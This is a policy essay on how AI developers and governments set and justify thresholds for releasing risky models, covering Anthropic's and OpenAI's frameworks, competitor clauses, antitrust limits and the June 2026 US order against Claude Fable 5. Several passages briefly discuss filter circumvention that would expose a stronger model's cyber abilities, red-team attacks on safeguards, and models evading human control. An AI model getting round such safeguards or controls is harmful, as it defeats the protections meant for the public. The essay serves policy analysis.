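Anthropic set up two application routes with Mythos 5.1. Cyber defenders apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which at launch offered other Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards and was due to add Mythos soon. Scientists apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and which had enrolled its first participants. Scientists in the program get filters designed for professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place. At launch, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

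Forlini reports that the first testers of Astra's most advanced cyber functions included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing trusted access program, but OpenAI would not name the companies. It planned to admit other defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue once it was confident the safeguards were well adjusted. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities.

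Giving large technology companies access first makes some sense, since a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. But it also gives those companies a tool their smaller competitors can't buy. A hospital outside the United States may face the same attackers as an American one and have to wait longer for help. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities protects nobody until engineers write the fixes and users install them, so a head start long enough for Microsoft may be too short for a water company with old equipment.

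Each new partner also adds some risk. Suppose every partner has a 1% chance each year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. A company can reduce this risk with stricter vetting and closer monitoring, but both take time and are hardest on small organizations with no security staff to fill in the forms.

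If only filters make the public version weaker, people may also be able to get around them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model underneath, so someone who gets past Fable's filters could use abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its tests had found no critical way around the cyber filters. A company could instead give the public a less capable model. Attackers could not turn it into the stronger one by defeating a filter, but every user would lose some abilities, including in subjects unrelated to weapons or hacking.

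## Is it worth holding back if competitors release anyway?

A careful company may reasonably ask what it achieves by delaying a model if a competitor releases a similar one next month. The argument for matching competitors has four steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on all developers, not on any one of them.
2. A developer that holds back alone removes little of that risk.
3. It also falls behind, and so loses influence over the industry and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.
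4. A developer's threshold should therefore depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic makes nearly this argument in the introduction to its current policy. It describes a collective action problem in which everyone might be safer if all developers were careful, but no single developer can make that happen. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", though it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

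### Does holding back alone remove little risk?

Total risk clearly depends on every developer. How much one of them can reduce it alone varies with the danger.

Someone who wants to build a weapon can use whichever model helps most. In the earlier break-even example, releasing Larch causes a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, and holding it back causes a loss of 1 if it is safe, so the developer should hold it back when the chance of danger is above 0.5%. Suppose a competitor now releases a model that gives attackers 90% as much help. If Larch is dangerous, holding it back now prevents a loss of only 20, so the break-even point rises to 4.8%. On these figures, the competitor's release justifies a much more lenient threshold.

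But if attackers can switch to the competitor's model, scientists and programmers can too. If they also get 90% of Larch's benefits elsewhere, a false alarm does only a tenth as much harm, and the break-even point falls back to 0.5%. The developer's own loss doesn't shrink in the same way, because customers who switch pay the competitor instead. Competition therefore gives the developer a much stronger reason to release Larch than it gives society.

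The argument is also weaker for a company in the lead. If no other model can do what Larch does, attackers have nothing to switch to until someone catches up.

The argument that holding back is pointless if competitors release anyway is weakest for loss of control. Suppose three companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is about 3%. If one company stops, that falls to about 2%, a third less. The reduction would be smaller if its competitors responded by taking bigger risks, but might be larger if they felt less pressure to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

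### Does a careful developer lose its influence?

A long pause would probably weaken a company, but a short one might not. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, Anthropic should also lose very little of its research lead.

Researchers could do some safety research during a pause by studying current models. In September, Amodei called these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The best reply is that some dangers may appear only in more advanced systems, so a company that stopped for years would eventually be studying the wrong models.

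The claim about influence also has a weakness that is easy to miss from inside a company, which is that staff at every company could believe theirs is the most responsible. They would then all race for the sake of safety, and most of them would be wrong. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic told colleagues that staff there were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly.

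### What the competitor clauses allow

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause for cases in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
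- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attacks and a competitor's stop 90%. OpenAI could weaken its own to 91%. If the competitor had the same clause, it couldn't go below 90%, because OpenAI's filters would still be stronger. Two companies with this clause therefore can't keep weakening their filters in response to each other.

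A third developer with no safeguards would change this, since any filter is more protective than none. Only the condition about overall risk would then restrain OpenAI, and that condition doesn't quantify "meaningfully".

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgment.

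According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy had escape clauses from the beginning. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic promised to press the US government to act.

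Until the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors were careless. For future models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

The policy now contains plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of promises that depend on competitors:

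| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
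| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are close together, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has made no promise to delay then, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. This is probably the most dangerous of the likely situations, and the argument for matching competitors is about this case.

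The promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The promises would not apply to a model that helped people make weapons but fell short of that threshold, though Anthropic plans to keep its weapons filters whatever its competitors do.

In April 2026 the company added that it might pause even if none of these situations applied. Its training delay in November, which Amodei called voluntary and unilateral, suggests it was serious about this.

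### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had prioritized competitiveness and growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research organization, judged that the level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

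Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it partly by arguing that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

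He also expects that a company pausing alone while the evidence is unclear would persuade nobody and would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity. He would rather look for the measures that reduce the most risk with the least harm to the business.

Karnofsky didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Events since then only partly fit his prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in 2026 without waiting for their competitors to do the same, but the delays were short, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for a year.

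GovAI's assessment, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, was rather negative at first but became more favorable. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do.

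They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved others to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies a release would attract much less attention. They also point out that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

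This assessment is fair. A company can tell the truth about its limits and still leave the public less protected than if it had kept its earlier promise.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* was much harsher. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized and published it on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses safety branding to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

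Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, so "quietly" is unfair. The charge of racing is more serious, because a leading company that cites its competitors as a reason not to slow down is also one of the competitors that others cite.

The signatories agree more about Anthropic than about what it should do. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that they included Beff Jezos, a leading voice in the movement to speed up technology. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent advocate of halting the race, also signed. The two would presumably disagree about whether any threshold should be lower.

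### How every release can look harmless

When companies compare each new model with their competitors' latest, the baseline keeps shifting, as Ziosi and colleagues warned. Suppose three imaginary companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, take turns releasing models. Attackers always use the most dangerous model available, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.10%. Each company releases a model only if it adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the existing risk.

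| Release | Yearly risk afterward | Added since the previous release (points) | Added since the start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's first model | 0.15% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Birch's first model | 0.20% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cedar's first model | 0.25% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cedar's fourth model | 0.70% | 0.05 | 0.60 |

After 12 releases the risk is seven times as high as at the start, and every company has obeyed its own rule.

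None of them can easily fix this alone. If each company offers only its newest model, Cedar's carries a risk of 0.70%, Birch's 0.65% and Alder's 0.60%. If only Cedar withdrew its model, the risk would fall by just 0.05 percentage points. If only Alder or only Birch withdrew, the risk would not change. If all three withdrew, it would fall by 0.60 points. Each company can truthfully say that its own model makes little difference, although together the three models account for most of the risk.

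One solution is to measure every release against the starting point. Under the same limit, the companies could then release new models only with safeguards that keep the total risk at or below 0.15%. But this works only if every company adopts it. If Cedar ignores the rule and releases a model with a risk of 0.70%, Alder and Birch can't bring the total down by being strict.

So comparing a release with what competitors are doing helps predict what one company's decision will change, but it is a poor way to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could avoid confusing the two by publishing both figures. It could also estimate the total if every competitor followed the same rule, which would have exposed the problem before Alder's first release.

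Anthropic must acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead on the grounds that its own models add little, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

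When such an argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. If Cedar followed these rules, it could still release the model, but it would have to disclose both the 0.70% and the 0.05 points.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a company that wants to hold back. Anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by some months.

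Suppose the gap is eight months. If Larch's developer holds it back for three months, attackers have to wait three months, but if it holds Larch back for a year, they wait only eight, because they can then download an equivalent open model. At that point Larch's filters also lose much of their value but still block legitimate users, so the developer could reasonably relax them for abilities that the open model also has.

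A precaution is still useful even though the gap limits how long it works. Eight months is long enough to fix many software flaws, though not to prepare for most pathogens. Closed models also keep improving, so the most dangerous abilities at any given time will usually be ones that nobody can download yet.

Releasing a model can also help competitors catch up sooner, because they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. If they need access to Larch to imitate it, holding it back delays them too, and strict limits on who can use it might do the same.

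### Can caution spread?

Competitors may also copy one another's precautions, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Part of the pressure to do so comes from recruits. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. Other developers can also adopt safety techniques that a company has published.

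Some evidence beyond his word supports this. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters for biological weapons like its own. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

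Companies copied one another's safety frameworks, but not necessarily because of recruits or customers. METR was promoting these frameworks in 2023, and governments asked for them at the Seoul summit the following year, so many companies might have written one without Anthropic's example.

The practices that spread also placed a fairly small burden on companies, since writing a framework doesn't delay a product and weapons filters have become cheap to run. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's pause influenced Anthropic's training delay three months later, because both followed the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei urged every company to treat as its own.

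Looser commitments can spread in the same way. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which then gives companies a reason to weaken them further. Researchers at GovAI worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to promise less without adding public reports, as Anthropic did.

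Amodei argues that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic then has to race toward superintelligence as well, which encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works from second place, though less strongly. If so, a company could accept a somewhat smaller lead in return for stricter thresholds without giving up its influence.

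Mowshowitz suggests that some recruits may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

If no company wants to hold back alone, they could all agree to hold back together, but such an agreement may break US antitrust law. The law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that stop competing can leave customers with worse products or higher prices.

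On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his first essay calling for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent subscribers across the country, and argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this makes a subscription less valuable.

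The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Safety advocates could use the same words to explain why companies need to coordinate.

The plaintiffs object to companies arranging collective restraint among themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Public praise for a competitor's essay is not obviously an agreement, since companies can reach similar views independently, and the suit may well fail. But the threat of litigation could still discourage companies from discussing how long to delay a particular model.

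This leaves companies most free to hold back alone, which they consider the least effective option. A published promise like Anthropic's, to match the safeguards of careful competitors, might avoid part of the problem because each company would decide for itself after watching the others. But such a promise works only if companies can see how careful their competitors are, and they would learn that most easily by talking to one another.

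Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

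His suspicion has some basis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An agreement that kept every company at its current level would keep the leader ahead, whatever its motives. An exemption limited to sharing test results and safeguards would pose less of this risk than one that let companies set release dates together.

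Companies can also coordinate through the government. On September 29, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them might suffer little beyond damage to its reputation. No Chinese developer signed, so American companies can still make much the same argument for matching their competitors.

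## Who should set the threshold, and what must they show?

Frontier companies mostly set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. An outside evaluator or a government could do either job instead. Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk the public should accept, which is a political choice. Judging whether a model has crossed it is mainly a technical task, so one body could set the threshold and another could apply it.

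### Companies, evaluators and governments

A developer knows its own model best because it has the training records, can run tests that outsiders can't, and sees how customers use the product. But it knows little about who is trying to build a weapon. It also has an incentive to release too early, because it keeps the revenue but could never pay for the damage if its model contributed to a pandemic. The people who might die in that pandemic have no say in who runs the company.

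Outside evaluators such as METR understand the tests and earn nothing from sales of the model. But they are unelected, they see only what the company lets them see, and they may worry that a harsh report will cause them to lose access next time.

A government has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, since voters can replace it and courts can overrule it. It also has intelligence about hostile groups. But few officials can test a frontier model, and a government may favor its own country's companies or use its power to punish critics. A pandemic started with a model's help would also kill people in countries whose governments had no say in the threshold.

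This suggests that governments should set the limit on risk and companies should run most of the tests, with evaluators checking the results. Anthropic takes a similar view in its policy. It says that ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It adds that countries should harmonize their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

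### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule out danger, but OpenAI doesn't treat a high score as proof of danger, so it also looks at other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

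The company then documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make those reasons no longer hold. At least every six months, it checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Consulting outside experts is optional.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each model. Staff draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the company's scaling policy, then approve the report and any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually see it only afterward.

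If Anthropic concludes that a model it uses only internally is much riskier than any it has described publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, and others get a version with a few redactions. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but none lets an employee stop a release.

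Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions, though the Trust can ask for one at any time. The Trust must approve the reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then the chief executive has approved the report, so their criticism will usually come too late to change the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

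It is unclear whether the duty to get a review now applies. The duty depends on a particular model, which counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. But that threshold can depend on the pace of the whole company's research, and Anthropic says it has met the threshold as a company but not with its newest released model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, both companies began letting outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

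OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Access of this kind can change what the public learns, as it did when METR made its calculation from Anthropic's unredacted August report. But a delay in publication could matter as much as a redaction. If an evaluator finds a serious problem a week before a release and publishes a month later, customers will already have the model.

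None of these evaluators can stop a release. That may make it easier for a company to be open with them, but it also means they have to persuade someone else to act.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's code of practice has the most detailed rules for accepting risk. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The company can't go ahead until it has reduced any unacceptable risk. It must also send regulators a report on the model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

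The code leaves the company to decide what "acceptable" means. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match this definition, but its summary leaves out serious injuries.

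The law doesn't define how probable a risk must be to count as "material". Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer can therefore set a lax threshold without breaking the law, as long as it follows the threshold it sets.

The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and is much closer to California's law, though it requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days.

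### Who can block a release?

The US federal government set up a voluntary review of AI models through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Because the tests concern only cyberattacks, a model that was dangerous solely because it helped people make pathogens would not be covered.

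The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. In a letter on June 30, the department said a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

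During those 18 days, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy organization, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the request was voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The group accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which could let a president approve a friendly company's model and hold up a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election.

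CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but was still keeping it secret in September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public test of hacking ability would help hackers and let developers train their models for it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their model.

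The power to stop a release is therefore spread across several bodies:

| Body | Power over a release |
|---|---|
| Chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic | Make the decision, at Anthropic together with the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's board | Can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors |
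| Outside evaluators | Can criticize but not block |
| California and New York | Can seek penalties for breaking the disclosure rules, but these laws don't let them block a model in advance |
| European Commission | Can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses |
| US government | Has no licensing power under the June order, but has used export controls |

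### Should governments have that power?

*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

Amodei's November essay develops this idea in five principles for legislation. Three concern evidence: companies would assess their models' risks, government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The other two are a speed limit on AI improving itself and a way of pacing frontier development. The government could block a model's training, internal use or public release if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

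The essay doesn't define an unacceptable risk, but Anthropic's leaked October draft put numbers on the harm, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Courts could apply a number more easily, but a vaguer standard would let officials act on dangers that nobody can yet quantify.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws.

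Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside his company. So far the White House has preferred voluntary measures. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord that six companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

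The AI Futures Project has a different objection. It thinks AI is moving too fast but doubts that thresholds can slow it down. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes systems in which a company must halt development unless it can convince auditors that a model is safe.

Westover worries mainly that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, companies would press them to approve, and regulators might favor some companies over others. As a result, companies would probably carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

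Even perfect judgments about releases would leave some dangers. Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. A company that followed its predictions could still develop a powerful new training method that thieves steal and use to build a dangerous model. A promise to stop when danger is near might also take effect too late, because the company wouldn't have tested its ability to stop before then. And the promise would reassure competitors less than slowing down immediately would.

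The group would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their computers and that independent auditors check these reports. In one example, research on new capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

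An auditor can measure computing power more easily than safety, but people would still argue about what to count, since work on making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful. A fixed cap would also loosen as methods became more efficient, because companies could make more progress with the same computing power.

More importantly, a cap on research doesn't distinguish between models. Suppose a company stays within its 15% and produces Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, which turns out to help novices make a pathogen. Someone still has to decide whether to release it. A compute cap suits the risks from automated research and loss of control, where the danger grows with the speed of progress and tests are weakest, but it can't replace a threshold for weapons risks.

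The AI Futures Project doesn't reject thresholds altogether. Westover thinks risk assessment is important for choosing the right pace, and Lifland supports giving the government power to block releases. Lifland expects contested judgments and "many huge problems", but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. These expected disputes and problems are a strong reason to require whoever decides to explain their decisions in writing.

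### A model justification

Suppose Larch's developer has to explain its decision in a document that an outsider could check. The items below combine what companies already promise to report with additions suggested by earlier sections. The entries for Larch are invented.

| Item | What the developer might write | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A small group with basic technical training uses Larch to make a known pathogen. | Anthropic and OpenAI both describe such threats |
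| Threshold | Larch crosses it by raising novices' success in a laboratory trial by 10 percentage points. After safeguards, we accept at most 0.0001 added attacks a year. We set both limits before testing. | OpenAI sets scores in advance for some tests; the yearly limit follows from the analysis |
| Standard of evidence | We treat Larch as over the threshold unless the whole 95% confidence interval is below 10 points. | Analysis |
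| Test results | 78 of 300 novices succeeded with Larch and 60 of 300 without it, a gain of 6 points (95% interval: −1 to 13). We cannot rule out 10 points. | Anthropic reports test results; the error estimate follows from the analysis |
| Residual risk | Testers attacked the safeguards 300 times without success. We estimate at most 0.00009 added attacks a year, or 0.0009 if hostile groups try ten times as often as we assume. | Both companies assess residual risk; the figures follow from the analysis |
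| Benefits | Vaccine researchers would save time, and patients would gain most. We would gain revenue, which we do not count as a public benefit. | Anthropic weighs benefits against risks; naming who receives them follows from the analysis |
| Cost of delay | Waiting three months would cost us about $200 million in sales. Scientists without early access would lose three months of use. | Analysis |
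| Dissent | Two of our nine reviewers wanted a general release now, and one opposed any release. Their reasons are attached. | Anthropic shares internal feedback with its board; publishing it follows from the analysis |
| Outside review | An evaluator read the full document before we decided. It accepts the trial but thinks real attackers may be more skilled than our testers. | Anthropic has a review process; completing it before the decision follows from the analysis |
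| What would change our minds | We will allow general release after 3,000 attacks on the safeguards without a success. We will suspend access if someone finds a reliable way past them. | OpenAI records what could undermine its reasons; the evidence for relaxing a limit follows from the analysis |

With these results, the developer decides to release Larch only to vetted laboratories for now.

The standard of evidence has to be set before the trial, because a company that chooses it after seeing the result can choose the conclusion too. The interval for Larch includes zero, so a company that wanted to release it could truthfully report that the trial found no significant effect, while a more cautious company could report that the trial didn't rule out a dangerous one.

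The figures for residual risk use the earlier example, in which Larch without safeguards would add 0.009 attacks a year. If testers try to break the safeguards 300 times and always fail, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. That leaves at most about 0.00009 attacks a year, just below the limit of 0.0001. But nobody knows how often hostile groups will try, and if they try ten times as often as assumed, the risk could be nine times the limit. After 3,000 failed attempts, testers could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% would succeed, and Larch would meet the limit even if hostile groups tried ten times as often. The condition for a general release follows from this calculation.

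All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers are as good as real attackers, which the outside evaluator doubts. The baseline of 0.009 could also be badly wrong, and Westover's "stamp of approval" could just as easily go on a document that is well written but inaccurate. But because the numbers are written down, a critic who thinks the company has underestimated the number of hostile groups can change that figure and check whether the decision still holds.

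Some details would have to stay secret, such as which laboratory steps Larch explains best. Anthropic already says where it has redacted its public reports and tries to explain why briefly. A developer could do the same and give the full version to the evaluator and the government.

### Testing the June order

The same items can apply to a decision to block a model, since a government that withholds a useful product also owes people an explanation. The US order against Fable and Mythos is a good example because it affected many customers.

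The public knows roughly what the threat was. The law firm Greenberg Traurig relays Anthropic's account that officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic said publicly that the problem was narrow and that it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

The government published no threshold that Fable had crossed, no test results and no estimate of the remaining risk. It also didn't explain how it had weighed the harm to customers, which extended to Americans because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

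It is also unclear what ended the restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer couldn't work out from that statement what requirements its own model would have to meet.

Officials may have had good classified evidence, and moving quickly was reasonable if they believed attackers could use the flaw at once. In an emergency, a government could issue a short order and publish a fuller justification within, say, two weeks. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. A judge would have much more to examine if the government had to write down its threshold and evidence.

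### Changing a threshold

Whoever sets a threshold will sometimes need to change it, because tests improve and society becomes better prepared. But a company might loosen a threshold just as its own model reaches it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new policy by the day it takes effect and records what changed. At OpenAI, many senior staff can propose changes to the 2026 framework, and the legal department manages the process. OpenAI presents important changes to a board committee for oversight. It publishes its reasons within 30 days of making those changes, so a looser threshold could apply for a month before the public hears about it. It also reviews the framework at least once a year.

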